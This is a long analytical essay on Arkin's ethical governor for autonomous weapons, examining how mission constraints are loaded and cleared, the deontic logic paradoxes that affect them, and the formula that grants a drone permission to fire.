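The project's "ethical adaptor", the component that simulates guilt, can also change the constraints after a violation. Arkin and colleagues would allow this only between missions, and would have the system explain each change to the operator before the next mission.

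### One mission, from loading to clearing

On a patrol like those in the group's simulations, a drone follows a set route over two kill zones and must attack any enemy convoy it finds there.

The prototype loads the rules in five steps. First, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server that stands in for the US military's information network verifies them. Second, the operator picks a mission that a commander has already approved. Third, the software shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, along with news reports of relevant past cases, and the operator has to accept each one. Fourth, the software shows any prohibitions added or changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the software passes the constraints to the governor. The order to attack convoys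 and the ban on firing outside the mission's boundaries are now active, alongside the long-term rules on hospitals and cultural property.

The review concentrates on obligations, which makes sense because only obligations can give the robot a reason to kill. However, a badly written prohibition can also get people killed by failing to stop an attack. The operator sees only new prohibitions and has to rely on what they remember from the course for older ones.

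An hour into the flight, headquarters learns that allied troops have entered the second kill zone and closes it. How the robot receives this change depends on where the zone's coordinates are stored, and Arkin's group described two arrangements. In the prototype, the boundaries are part of the mission data from which the software generates evidence, and the stored rule only forbids firing outside them. Elsewhere, the group wrote that the constraints themselves encode the kill zones. Under the first arrangement, headquarters can change the boundaries without editing either memory, so no safeguard on constraints would catch a mistyped coordinate. Under the second, someone has to edit short-term memory while the drone is in the air.

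The published design has no procedure for that edit. Since the governor retrieves the active constraints whenever it checks an attack, a change would presumably take effect at the next check. This is fine for a new prohibition, but a new obligation is riskier because the operator accepted the original ones before take-off and nobody has accepted this one. The group's override rules already let one operator stop the robot from firing but require two people together to make it fire. It would make sense to handle amendments the same way, with new prohibitions applying at once and new obligations waiting for approval.

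Someone should clear the mission rules when the drone lands. The design implies this but assigns the job to nobody, and the constraint record has no field for an expiry date. Although a leftover prohibition would only make the next mission more restrictive, a leftover obligation could send the robot after convoys on a road that allied forces have since started to use. A translator can reduce this risk by writing a time limit into the condition, so that the obligation lapses at 18:00, for example.

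### When the stored rules conflict

The design works best when a mission order conflicts with an encoded law, because the prohibition takes precedence. Like rules of engagement for human troops, a mission order can add to the law's prohibitions but cannot cancel any of them.

Arkin and colleagues tested such a conflict on the software that briefs operators, using a case from a 2006 news report in which US forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The software displayed both the mission's requirement to fire on such targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The only user was an experimenter playing a novice, so the test showed that the software displays both rules, but not how well real operators would understand them.

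A robot with this design would in effect disobey some unlawful orders, which many people seem to want. In the opinion survey that Arkin summarised for the Army, 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the wider public may think differently. The governor's power to refuse is also narrower than the right described in the survey, because it can block an order only if a stored prohibition covers the case. If an officer orders attacks on anyone who digs beside a road at night, and no prohibition covers a farmer repairing a ditch, the robot may attack the farmer.

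Orders from two commanders can also conflict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require each commander's rules to comply with those of senior commanders, but the constraint record has no field for rank, so a captain's prohibition overrides a general's obligation. This is usually safer, though it may not be what the general wanted.

Protected sites can change status during a mission. If a school becomes a field hospital, the rule in long-term memory can stay the same because it covers hospitals in general. The robot's data on hospital locations has to change, but the design does not specify who updates it. A different problem arises if enemy soldiers start shooting from an existing hospital. The group's description of its hospital rule omits the law's exception for misuse. Unless the stored condition includes that exception, the robot cannot attack until two people have used their keys, and the shooting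 may be over by then.

In a coalition, the partners have to decide whose law goes into long-term memory. Britain has joined the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, and the United States has not. The simplest solution is for each robot to carry the law that binds its own country. Similarly, American troops try to agree on common rules of engagement with their partners, but keep their own if that fails. The partners could also combine their prohibitions, which would create no contradictions but might leave very few targets their robots were allowed to attack. Arkin's group did not address this, and the origin field in its example reads only "Laws of war", with no treaty or country.

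A lost radio link is probably the hardest case. Suppose an enemy jams the link and, five minutes later, headquarters cancels the order to attack convoys. The robot still has the old obligation in short-term memory and needs no further approval to act on it. The published design has no rule that makes an obligation lapse when the link fails. The existing record could express such a rule, for example as a prohibition on firing when the last message from headquarters is more than ten minutes old. But an enemy could then stop the robot from firing by jamming the link. A commander might reasonably allow a long interval for a tank hunt in an empty desert and a very short one over a town.

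### Rules that are too tight or too loose

The political scientist Scott Sagan distinguished two kinds of error in rules of engagement. Rules that are too tight may leave troops unable to defend themselves or complete the mission, while rules that are too loose may allow force that their government did not want. A reaction against one error can contribute to the other. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew never fired in the ship's defence. Navy investigators blamed the ship's officers more than the rules, but US commanders in the Gulf then put more emphasis on acting before an attacker fires. The following year, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

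In Arkin's design, the damage from either error depends partly on which database holds the rule. A bad mission rule should disappear when the mission ends, but a bad long-term rule affects every robot that carries it, on every mission. The two keys that protect long-term rules from change also make a bad one slower to correct.

A prohibition that is too tight is also easier to discover than one that is too loose. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the constraint responsible, so staff can examine that constraint the same day. If a loose prohibition lets an attack go ahead, there is no such report, and people may discover the mistake only if someone investigates the casualties. Because the reports cover only blocked attacks, staff who revise the rules mainly in response to them will tend to loosen the rules over time.

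## The logic of permitted, obligatory and forbidden actions

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that tries to work out how obligations, prohibitions and permissions relate to each other and what follows from them in combination. The type and condition stored in each constraint do not settle these questions. In 2007 Arkin considered one of the more advanced deontic systems for his robot, but the 2009 prototype used something much simpler.

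### Standard deontic logic

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic with a 1951 paper. Ernst Mally's earlier system, published in 1926, implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case. Mally reluctantly accepted this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. But such a logic cannot describe a war crime, because it implies that no obligation is ever violated.

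Standard deontic logic, which grew out of von Wright's work, adds one symbol to ordinary logic. If A is a statement such as "the drone attacks the truck", O(A) means that A is obligatory. "O" and "not" together are enough to define the other categories:

| Status of A | Definition | Acceptable worlds in which A is true |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O(A) | All |
| Forbidden | O(not A) | None |
| Permitted | not O(not A) | At least one |
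| Optional | neither O(A) nor O(not A) | Some but not all |

The last column gives the possible-worlds reading. A possible world is a complete way things could go, and it is acceptable if everything obligatory happens in it. The logic assumes there is always at least one acceptable world.

Three of its rules matter for what follows. The arrow means "if … then":

- Distribution: from O(A → B) and O(A), infer O(B).
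- No conflicts: from O(A), infer not O(not A). In other words, whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- Inheritance: if A logically implies B, then O(A) implies O(B).

Arkin takes three relations between permissible, obligatory and forbidden actions from *Moral Minds*, a 2006 book by the psychologist Marc Hauser. A permissible action is potentially obligatory but not forbidden, an obligatory action is permissible and not forbidden, and a forbidden action is neither permissible nor obligatory. All three hold in standard deontic logic, provided that "potentially" means only that a permitted action may or may not also be obligatory. Standard deontic logic also implies that any action that is not forbidden is permitted, but Hauser's relations don't, so they allow an action to be neither forbidden nor permitted.

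On these definitions, a drone under orders to destroy a convoy is also permitted to attack it. The soldier with the 1991 card could fire on a supply truck but did not have to, a status the table calls "optional". Logicians have often called such acts "indifferent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) criticises that term because an optional act can still be better or worse than the alternative. For example, a pilot may have no duty to spare a column of frightened conscripts, but few people would call the choice indifferent. Standard deontic logic has no way to record that one optional act is better than another.

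### Weak and strong permission

An action has weak permission if no rule forbids it, and strong permission if some rule expressly allows it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates this with pet rules that let people choose whether to keep cats but don't mention bobcats. Keeping a cat therefore has strong permission, while keeping a bobcat has only weak permission. Standard deontic logic can't distinguish the two because it defines "permitted" as "not forbidden".

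Express permissions in law often work as exceptions to a prohibition. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) gives as examples permission to enter a restricted area and permission to use somebody's personal data. In war, the rule that lets an army attack a misused hospital after a warning has been ignored is a strong permission of this kind. The 1991 card also gave soldiers strong permission to engage enemy military personnel and vehicles.

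The laws of war rely heavily on prohibitions. On a common reading, an attack on a target is lawful unless some rule prohibits it, which is weak permission. The laws also contain some strong permissions, such as the combatant's right under Additional Protocol I to take part directly in hostilities. British courts had to decide which kind of permission applied to detention in Afghanistan. In a case brought by a detainee, Serdar Mohammed, the High Court ruled in 2014 that the laws of war regulated detention in that conflict but did not grant a power to detain. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015. Two years later the Supreme Court found a power to detain in UN Security Council resolutions instead.

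The difference between weak and strong permission matters more for a robot than for a lawyer because the robot's list of prohibitions is certain to have gaps. If a program treats everything unlisted as permitted, it may shoot whenever the translator forgot to encode the relevant prohibition. Suppose nobody encoded the ban on attacking people who parachute from a damaged aircraft. A program that relied on weak permission would find nothing against firing at them, while one that required strong permission would hold fire because no rule allowed the attack.

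The law partly guards against the inference that an act is permitted because no treaty forbids it. In cases that no treaty covers, Additional Protocol I keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A lawyer can appeal to this clause, but it is far too vague to encode as a condition.

A logician can represent gaps in the rules by distinguishing "the rules state that A is permitted" from "A is permitted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operator for this, read as "according to this set of rules". The stored rules might then not classify an attack as permitted, obligatory or forbidden, and an engineer could make the robot hold fire in every such case. Arkin's design achieves a similar effect by requiring an order that makes the attack obligatory, but a broad order fills the gap again.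 For example, "Attack any enemy soldiers in the kill zone" covers the parachutists if they are soldiers and land there.

### Duties that arise from a violation

Some obligations apply only to someone who is breaking another obligation. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and they are important in the laws of war. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which bans attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, violating these bans does not release anyone from their other obligations towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. For example, an army that unlawfully shells a village must still warn the villagers if it can.

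In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic handles such duties badly. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he stays at home, he ought not to tell them that. For a military version, let S mean "the battery shells the village" and W mean "the battery warns the villagers to leave". A false alarm would send families onto a dangerous road, so the battery should not warn them unless it is going to fire.

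1. The battery ought not to shell the village: O(not S).
2. It ought to be that if the battery does not shell, it does not warn: O(not S → not W).
3. If the battery does shell, it ought to warn: S → O(W).
4. The battery shells the village: S.

These four sentences could easily all be true. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

5. O(not W), from 1 and 2 by distribution.
6. O(W), from 3 and 4.
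7. Not O(not W), from 6 by the rule against conflicts. This contradicts 5.

Rewriting the sentences removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If sentence 3 becomes O(S → W), to match sentence 2, it follows from sentence 1. This is because the battery does not shell in any acceptable world, and in ordinary logic "if S then W" is true whenever S is false. "If the battery shells, it ought not to warn", written in the same form, would also follow. If sentence 2 instead becomes "not S → O(not W)", it is true whatever comes after the arrow, because S is true.

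In 1984 James Forrester described a sharper case, known as the gentle murder: a man ought not to murder, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. A similar problem arises when a drone chooses a weapon. Let A mean "the drone attacks the village" and L mean "the drone attacks the village with its least destructive weapon".

1. O(not A).
2. A → O(L).
3. A.
4. O(L), from 2 and 3.
5. L logically implies A, because an attack with the least destructive weapon is an attack.
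6. O(A), from 4 and 5 by inheritance.

According to line 6, the drone ought to attack the village. Under the rule against conflicts, this contradicts line 1. The contradiction arises from a sensible rule about limiting the damage.

One reply to Chisholm's case is that the man ought "ideally" to tell his neighbours he is coming but, since he will stay at home, his actual duty is to keep quiet. In Forrester's case, the same reply would make the ban on murder merely ideal and the gentle murder an actual duty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as hard to accept. The murderer could still avoid killing anyone, and his intention to kill shouldn't turn a less horrible killing into an obligation.

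Many philosophers blame inheritance for Forrester's result, and the rule causes trouble even when nobody has violated an obligation. If a soldier must take a prisoner to the rear, then by inheritance he must take the prisoner to the rear or shoot him, and shooting him would fulfil this second obligation. Alf Ross made the same point in 1941 with the example of posting a letter or burning it. Defenders of the rule answer that the weaker statement is true but misleading, since nobody who knew the full duty would express it that way. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as logic, but it would be less reassuring in a program that went through a list of derived obligations and marked each one it had fulfilled.

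### Conflicting obligations

Conflicting obligations lead to a contradiction in even fewer steps. Suppose headquarters orders a drone to destroy a convoy, and the convoy stops beside a hospital that the attack would damage. If C means "the drone destroys the convoy", the order gives O(C) and the law gives O(not C). By the rule against conflicts, O(C) implies not O(not C), which contradicts the O(not C) given by the law.

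In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover with these two rules could prove that the drone ought to bomb the hospital. Removing the rule against conflicts doesn't prevent this:

1. O(C) and O(not C), from the order and the law.
2. O(C and not C), because standard deontic logic combines separate obligations into one.
3. "C and not C" logically implies every statement, including "the drone bombs the hospital".
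4. O(the drone bombs the hospital), from 2 and 3 by inheritance.

Logicians call this deontic explosion. It also makes any other action obligatory, so the logic no longer gives any guidance at all.

In law, the first conflict is only apparent, because an unlawful order does not bind anyone, but standard deontic logic cannot express that one rule outranks another. Lawful duties can also conflict. An army must collect the wounded, and a unit with one vehicle may have wounded men at both ends of a valley. The unit can fulfil either duty alone but not both. If the logic combines the two duties into one obligation, and also includes the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, the result is again a contradiction.

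There are three well-studied ways to stop the explosion: refusing to combine separate obligations, restricting inheritance, or changing ordinary logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. Each also blocks some harmless reasoning. Suppose the drone is ordered to photograph a bridge and, if it does, to send the picture to headquarters. It ought to send the picture, but all three remedies, in their simple forms, block that conclusion, even though the bridge has nothing to do with the convoy. Adaptive logics avoid this by suspending the standard rules only for the obligations that conflict.

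### Conditional obligation

One way to repair contrary-to-duty cases is to treat "if S, then W is obligatory" as a single conditional obligation, written O(W | S). The logic then ranks worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable. O(W | S) is true if the battery gives a warning in all the best worlds where it shells the village. The unconditional O(not W) is true if it gives no warning in the best worlds overall, where there is no shelling. The two statements describe different sets of worlds, so they no longer conflict. The same change blocks the gentle murder paradox, because "given an attack, use the least destructive weapon" does not imply that anyone ought to attack.

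The difficulty is deriving an actual obligation from a conditional one. If O(W) follows as soon as S is true, some inferences from the duty not to shell must be given up, or the contradiction returns. If O(W) never follows, the rule about warnings has no effect. A common compromise is to derive O(W) only once S is settled, meaning that it is too late to prevent S.

This compromise works poorly for the villagers. Two hours before the shelling, the commander has made up his mind but could still call it off. The shelling is not yet settled for him, so his only unconditional duties are not to shell and therefore not to warn. His duty to warn arises only when the shells are in the air and a warning is almost useless. The compromise works better for a signals officer who cannot stop the battery. For him the shelling is already settled, so he ought to warn the village now. Because what is settled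 depends on the agent, the logic needs some account of agents and their choices.

### Defeasible rules with priorities

A defeasible rule supports a conclusion unless a stronger rule supports the opposite. Defeasible deontic logic attaches obligations and permissions to such rules and ranks conflicting rules. Horner and colleagues had language models translate telecoms law into this logic.

Three rules for a drone could look like this:

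| Rule | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Enemy mortars are firing from a building | Attacking the building is obligatory |
| Hospital ban | The building is a hospital | Attacking it is forbidden |
| Misuse exception | The enemy fires from the hospital and has ignored a warning | Attacking it is permitted |

A lawyer ranks the exception above the ban and the ban above the order. When mortars first open fire from the hospital, the order and the ban both apply, and the ban takes precedence. Once the enemy has ignored a warning, the exception overrides the ban. A complete version would also check proportionality and the other precautions. Ranking the rules this way allows exceptions without rewriting the ban. In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one, so the translator would have to build every exception into the ban's condition.

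Priorities suit the laws of war because many of the rules have this form. As *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* points out, one prohibition can have several permissions that override it, ranked in order of preference. The extra power need not make the program slow, since Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute the conclusions of basic defeasible logic in time proportional to the size of the rule set. But somebody has to rank the rules. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, a cautious system draws neither conclusion, and a weapon should then hold fire.

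Priorities handle conflicts and exceptions more cleanly than contrary-to-duty cases. The misuse exception lifts the ban on attacking the hospital, so an attack doesn't violate that ban, whereas a battery that unlawfully shells a village violates a ban that still holds. If an engineer encoded "if the battery shells, it must warn" as an exception that defeats the ban, the shelling would no longer count as a violation. Some versions of defeasible deontic logic therefore handle these cases separately, by listing a first duty and then a substitute that comes into force if someone violates the first.

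### Horty's logic of agency

In standard deontic logic, O(A) means that A ought to be the case and doesn't identify who has to act, whereas an order to a robot is about what the robot ought to do. Von Wright began with acts in 1951, but Goranko's *How deontic logic ought to be* (2020) describes a later shift from what people ought to do to what ought to be the case.

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, builds on a theory of action in which time branches into many possible futures. At any moment an agent has several choices, and each choice rules out some of those futures. The agent "sees to it that" A if A is true in every future that its choice leaves open. If a drone fires a missile at a truck and the missile might miss, the drone does not see to it that the truck is destroyed, even if the missile hits.

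A translator who has an operator for "sees to it that" can distinguish duties that O alone would not. The Fourth Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict to "respect" and "protect" civilian hospitals. "Respect" means, roughly, that the drone ought not to see to it that the hospital is damaged. "Protect" is closer to a duty to see to it that the hospital is not damaged, which may require the drone's side to stop others from damaging it.

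"The drone ought to fire" does not mean the same as "it ought to be that the drone fires", according to Horty's *Agency and deontic logic* (2001). His example is a gambler with $5, who can keep it or stake it on a bet that leaves him with either $10 or nothing. The best possible future is the one in which he bets and wins. If what ought to be is whatever happens in the best future, it ought to be that he gambles. But telling him to gamble would be poor advice, since he may lose everything.

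In the drone's version, a truck is on a street where a family may be about to step out of a doorway. If the drone fires, the best outcome is that the truck burns and the family stays indoors, and the worst is that the drone kills the family. If it holds fire, the truck escapes and nobody dies. A logic based only on the best outcome would require the drone to fire.

Horty instead compares choices by a dominance ordering, which he adapted from the study of decisions under uncertainty and introduced in *Agency and obligation* (1996). One choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever else happens, and better in at least one case. Firing is better if the family stays indoors, and holding fire is better if they come out, so neither choice dominates the other and neither is obligatory.

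Dominance reasoning is a clear improvement, though it may be less useful for a drone than for a gambler. It ignores probability, so it gives the same answer whether the chance that the family comes out is one in two or one in a million. It also makes both choices permissible, so the robot would still need a separate rule on risk to civilians. Critics have questioned whether Horty's problem is about agency, since similar cases arise where nobody is acting.

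Horty's logic can also handle some contrary-to-duty cases, at least those that unfold over time, according to *Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum. In these cases, the agent has one duty before its choice and another afterwards. But this doesn't help when the violation is an ongoing state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, in which a housing estate must have no dogs, but must have a warning sign if there is a dog. In a military equivalent, there ought to be no mines beside a village, but if there are, there ought to be a fence and signs. Both duties apply at the same time, regardless of who laid the mines or when.

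Arkin came to Horty's work through *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), in which Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello describe Horty's system as "AI-friendly". They wanted robots to take only actions that can be proved permissible. In his 2007 report, Arkin named Horty's system as a candidate for expressing the robot's constraints.

### What the prototype uses

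The design that Arkin's group published in 2009 still allowed constraints to be expressed in either propositional or deontic logic, and its diagram of the governor labelled the step that applies constraints "Deontic Logic". But the software used propositional logic, run by an interpreter written in the programming language Lisp.

In deontic logic, the cultural-property rule would be a single formula:

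(TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark) → O(not Fire)

The prototype stores only the part in brackets as a formula. It records the "O(not …)" as the word "Prohibition" in the type field, which the interpreter cannot use in inference. Only the surrounding program code gives this label its effect.

Arkin later described the logic slightly differently. In an interview by Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he said that much of the group's work used first-order predicate logic, which can make statements about every hospital or some hospital instead of only treating each sentence as a single unit. The one constraint that the group published in full contains no such statements. Arkin also said that deontic logic "may or may not matter" because it is just one approach.

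The simple version is faster to run and easier to explain. Checking a propositional condition against known facts takes one pass through the formula, which suits a governor that repeats the check for every proposed action. Proving theorems in a richer logic can take far longer, and for first-order logic no program can settle every question. The governor can also identify the constraint that blocked an attack and display its description, whereas a proof might be pages long. Arkin told Weng that transparency was the main attraction of deontic logic over neural networks, and the prototype retains most of that transparency.

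The prototype also avoids the paradoxes, because it never derives one obligation from another. The conditions for an order to attack a convoy and a ban on attacking near a hospital can both be true without causing a logical explosion. The ban takes priority because the program tests it first. This is a priority rule like those of defeasible logic, but with only two ranks and no exceptions. The gentle murder paradox can't arise either, because the governor chooses a weapon only after finding that no prohibition forbids the proposed attack.

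However, the labels mean less than they do in deontic logic, where a drone that fails to attack a convoy it was ordered to destroy has violated an obligation. The governor does not record such violations, and it never starts an attack by itself. An active "obligation" only removes one obstacle to an attack that the controller has already proposed, so it works more like what logicians call a strong permission.

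The first practical loss is the ability to state exceptions separately. Without a permission type or a ranking, the translator has to write each exception into the condition of every prohibition it affects.

Time is harder to represent. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a misused hospital loses its protection only after a warning has gone unheeded, and the warning must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A propositional condition can include "WarningIgnored", but another part of the software would have to record when the warning was given, how long the limit was and whether the misuse stopped, and the published design includes no such record.

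Sequences of actions raise a similar problem. Some logicians distinguish rules about the final state of a sequence from rules about every stage of it. A drone might have a lawful target and a lawful firing position but have to cross a neutral country's airspace to reach that position. The governor checks the proposed shot, so a rule about the route would have to be built into the planner. The constraints also cannot express the robot's obligations to people after a mistake, because they cover only lethal force.

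Arkin's group wrote that a more sophisticated reasoning engine could replace the Lisp interpreter without changing the rest of the governor. That is probably true of the program, but the constraint record would also need new fields for permissions, priorities and times. The simple logic may well be enough for a machine that only decides whether to fire, but it would prove inadequate almost immediately for a robot that also had to give warnings, guard prisoners or help the wounded.

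One of the missing abilities, detecting conflicts before take-off, would be easy to add even now. Since the conditions are propositional, a program could search for combinations of facts that trigger both an obligation and a prohibition. It might find, for example, that the order to attack convoys conflicts with the hospital rule whenever a convoy stops near a hospital. Staff could then change the order, or at least warn the operator that the drone would not attack in that case.

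## When the robot has permission to fire

The governor can't check a proposed attack until someone defines an acceptable one. Arkin did so in his 2007 report by sorting the robot's possible actions into sets, then giving a formula for permission to fire, the value that determines whether the weapon can fire.

### The set of permissible responses

A response is anything the robot's controller might propose in a given situation, such as turning, taking a photograph or releasing a missile. Arkin calls the set of all responses P. The lethal ones form a subset, P-lethal, which he divides into two parts with nothing left over. Ethical lethal responses satisfy the constraints, and unethical lethal responses do not. The permissible responses are whatever remains after removing the unethical lethal ones:

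P-permissible = P − P-unethical

Suppose a drone above a convoy and a hospital can keep circling, photograph the convoy, fire at the convoy or fire at the hospital. If the constraints allow the attack on the convoy, P-unethical contains only the attack on the hospital, and the other three responses are permissible.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, label each lethal response with the situation it belongs to. Firing at a convoy can therefore be ethical until a bus pulls up beside it. If the controller proposes an unethical lethal response, the governor must replace it with an acceptable alternative or with the "null response", in which case the robot does not carry out the proposed response.

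The formalism defines every non-lethal response as permissible, even a drone jamming a hospital's radios. That is reasonable for a component that only controls a weapon, but "permissible" here means only "not an unethical use of lethal force".

### Five requirements

The 2007 report sets five requirements for the robot's controller. In plain words, they are:

1. The robot may use lethal force only in situations that its constraints cover.
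2. It may carry out only permissible responses, so any lethal response must be an ethical one.
3. The system must suppress unethical lethal responses, turn them into acceptable ones, or have a controller that never produces them.
4. A lethal response needs at least one constraint, drawn from the rules of engagement, that obliges the robot to use lethal force in that situation.
5. The constraints must make the robot comply with discrimination and proportionality, including the principle of double intention. This is the philosopher Michael Walzer's demand that attackers actively try to reduce civilian harm and accept costs in doing so.

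The last requirement falls mainly on the people who write the constraints.

### The formula

Leaving human overrides aside, permission to fire in a situation S depends on two conditions:

PermissionToFire(S) ⇔ (every prohibition is upheld in S) AND (at least one obligation applies in S)

The double arrow means "if and only if", so the robot has permission to fire exactly when both conditions hold. Because the condition on prohibitions covers "every" prohibition and the condition on obligations requires "at least one" obligation, an empty prohibition set blocks nothing, while an empty obligation set keeps the robot from firing at all.

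In the table below, the drone has orders to attack enemy convoys but no orders about single vehicles, and a stored rule forbids attacks near hospitals.

| Target | Forbidden? | Obligated? | Permission to fire | What the governor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone enemy fuel truck beside a hospital | Yes | No | False | Blocks the attack, reports it and asks for a new plan |
| Enemy convoy beside a hospital | Yes | Yes | False | Blocks the attack, reports it and asks for a new plan |
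| Lone enemy fuel truck on an open road | No | No | False | Holds fire and continues the mission |
| Enemy convoy on an open road | No | Yes | True | Goes on to choose a weapon |

The governor treats the two hospital cases identically because it doesn't check the obligations if an attack violates a prohibition. Its report can therefore include the prohibition that protected the convoy, but not the order that the robot did not carry out.

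The formula refers to situations rather than targets, which could cause problems if implemented literally. If a convoy and a fuel truck are both in view, the order to attack convoys applies to the situation and might seem to authorise firing at the fuel truck. The prototype avoids this because its assertions describe the target of the proposed attack.

### Two opposite conventions for prohibitions

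In the 2007 formula, a prohibition is true when the proposed attack respects it. In the 2009 prototype, a prohibition's stored condition instead describes the violation, such as a target close to a cultural landmark, so every prohibition must be false before the robot may fire. Arkin and colleagues keep the prototype's convention, so they call the prohibition set "satisfied" if all its conditions are false, but the obligation set "satisfied" if any of its conditions is true.

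Both conventions work, but mixing them reverses the rule. Here is what happens to a single prohibition with the stored condition "target near a hospital":

| Target | Stored condition | Prototype's test (must be false) | 2007 formula on the same record (must be true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy beside a hospital | True | Blocks the attack | Lets it through |
| Convoy on an open road | False | Lets it through | Blocks the attack |

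If an engineer made this mistake for the whole database, the robot could fire only at a target that violated every prohibition at once. Few targets would, so the robot would hardly ever fire, and testers would soon find the mistake.

A single reversed record is probably more dangerous. Suppose a translator who has learned the 2007 convention enters "target not near a hospital" into the prototype. The robot will not attack convoys in open country, and it reports the hospital rule as the cause. Hurried staff may conclude that the rule is faulty and switch it off with the active flag. The robot then works normally on the open road, but no active prohibition protects hospitals. Two test cases for each rule, one attack it must block and one it must allow, would catch the original error.

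A small wording error in the paper could do as much damage. Arkin and colleagues write in one sentence that "CForbidden or CObligate" must be satisfied before the robot uses lethal force, but their algorithm requires both. A programmer who took the "or" literally would build a robot that is permitted to attack anything it has orders to attack, including a convoy beside a hospital.

### Situations that no rule covers

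If the robot meets a situation that its constraints do not cover, it may not use lethal force. Arkin compares this default to the "closed-world assumption" in computer science, under which a program treats any statement it cannot find in its records as false. Similarly, a traveller who sees no 3 a.m. train in a railway timetable concludes that there isn't one.

The formula enforces the default by requiring an obligation to fire. In a situation that nobody anticipated, there should be no order to fire, so permission stays false. This is one of the design's best features because it avoids the danger of relying on weak permission.

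However, as the case of the parachutists showed, an order can cover situations its author did not foresee. Suppose the drone must attack enemy tanks in the kill zone, and it finds one that its crew abandoned last week, with children climbing on it. The target is a tank, it is in the kill zone and there is no hospital or monument nearby, so the formula gives permission to fire. The children's lives depend on whether the sensors detect them and the later estimate of civilian harm includes them.

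Arkin's requirement that the constraints "cover" the situation is stronger than the test in his formula, which only checks whether somebody's order matches the situation. To meet the requirement fully, the robot would need some way to recognise that a scene differs from the ones its designers considered, even when all the stored conditions look normal.

### Why the robot needs an order

The most unusual part of the design is that the robot may carry out a lethal act only when it is obligated to, whereas permission is enough for a soldier.

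Arkin wants the robot to be more restrained than the law requires. Under his rule, it cannot seek out extra targets merely because they are lawful, so it cannot fire on a lone fuel truck unless someone decided in advance that the mission required destroying it.

The rule also makes it clearer who is responsible. Every shot depends on an obligation that one person wrote, another translated and the operator accepted before take-off. If the drone kills the crew of a fuel truck, investigators can ask those people why the mission included attacks on fuel trucks. If the drone had a general permission to attack lawful targets, each of them could say that the machine chose this kind of target.

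Arkin has also argued that this restricts a robot only as a soldier is restricted, since both receive a mission and may use lethal force only in support of it. The comparison is fair for a planned attack, but less convincing for a patrol that runs into the enemy on its way to guard a bridge, because the soldiers may shoot even if nothing in their orders requires it.

### Lawful attacks that count as unethical

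Attacking the fuel truck on the open road breaks no law, but no order requires it, so Arkin's formalism does not count it as an ethical lethal response. The formalism divides lethal responses into only ethical and unethical ones, so it classes the attack as unethical. Deontic logic would class it as optional, but the formalism has no such category for lethal force.

This result has some moral appeal, because killing a driver when no mission requires it is hard to defend, even if the law allows it. But Arkin takes his constraints from law and military orders, and a commander's decision about whether to put fuel trucks on the list does not settle whether it is right to destroy one. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the governor rests on a confusion between laws, the rules of just war, terms of engagement and moral rules. He seems right on this point,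 since the attack on the fuel truck is better described as unauthorised than as unethical.

The word "unethical" could mislead people who evaluate such robots. Suppose the governor stops 200 attacks in a year of patrols, 190 of them on lawful targets that no order covered. A report that the system had "prevented 200 unethical attacks" would wrongly suggest that it had averted 200 war crimes. Arkin's humanitarian case depends on comparing robots with soldiers, so the figures for the two need to measure the same thing.

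The prototype's algorithm distinguishes more carefully than the formalism between an attack that is prohibited and one that has not been ordered. In the code comments, the first case is labelled "permission denied by LOW", meaning the laws of war, and the second only as a lack of obligation to fire. Any statistics kept on the governor should record the two cases separately.

### Obligations that can lapse

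In the algorithm Arkin and colleagues published for the governor, an attack that violates no prohibition and is supported by an "obligation" must still pass a proportionality test. If the robot cannot keep civilian harm within the limit, it continues its mission without engaging the target.

This is legally correct, because an order to destroy a convoy does not oblige anyone to do so if the harm to civilians would be excessive. However, it means that the stored obligation is necessary but not sufficient for firing.

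The group's own example suggests that "obligation" was a loose choice of word. In the convoy demonstration, the mission description only authorised the drone to attack convoys, but the constraint stored in its memory required it to engage enemy convoys. Years later, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, reused the scenario for a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. There too, the mission description only authorises the attack.

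One could answer that the obligations are goals, which the robot pursues as far as the prohibitions allow. Arkin and colleagues describe the whole task as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for an option that meets a list of requirements, and they treat the ethical prohibitions as inviolable. This is a sensible way to build a robot, and it fits the algorithm better than the language of duty does.

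Renaming the obligations "authorisations" might change how people rely on the program, even though the code would stay the same. An infantry commander who hears that the drone "must" destroy any convoy on the northern road may leave that road unguarded. If a convoy then drives past an apartment building, the drone will hold fire, as it should, and the convoy will reach his troops.

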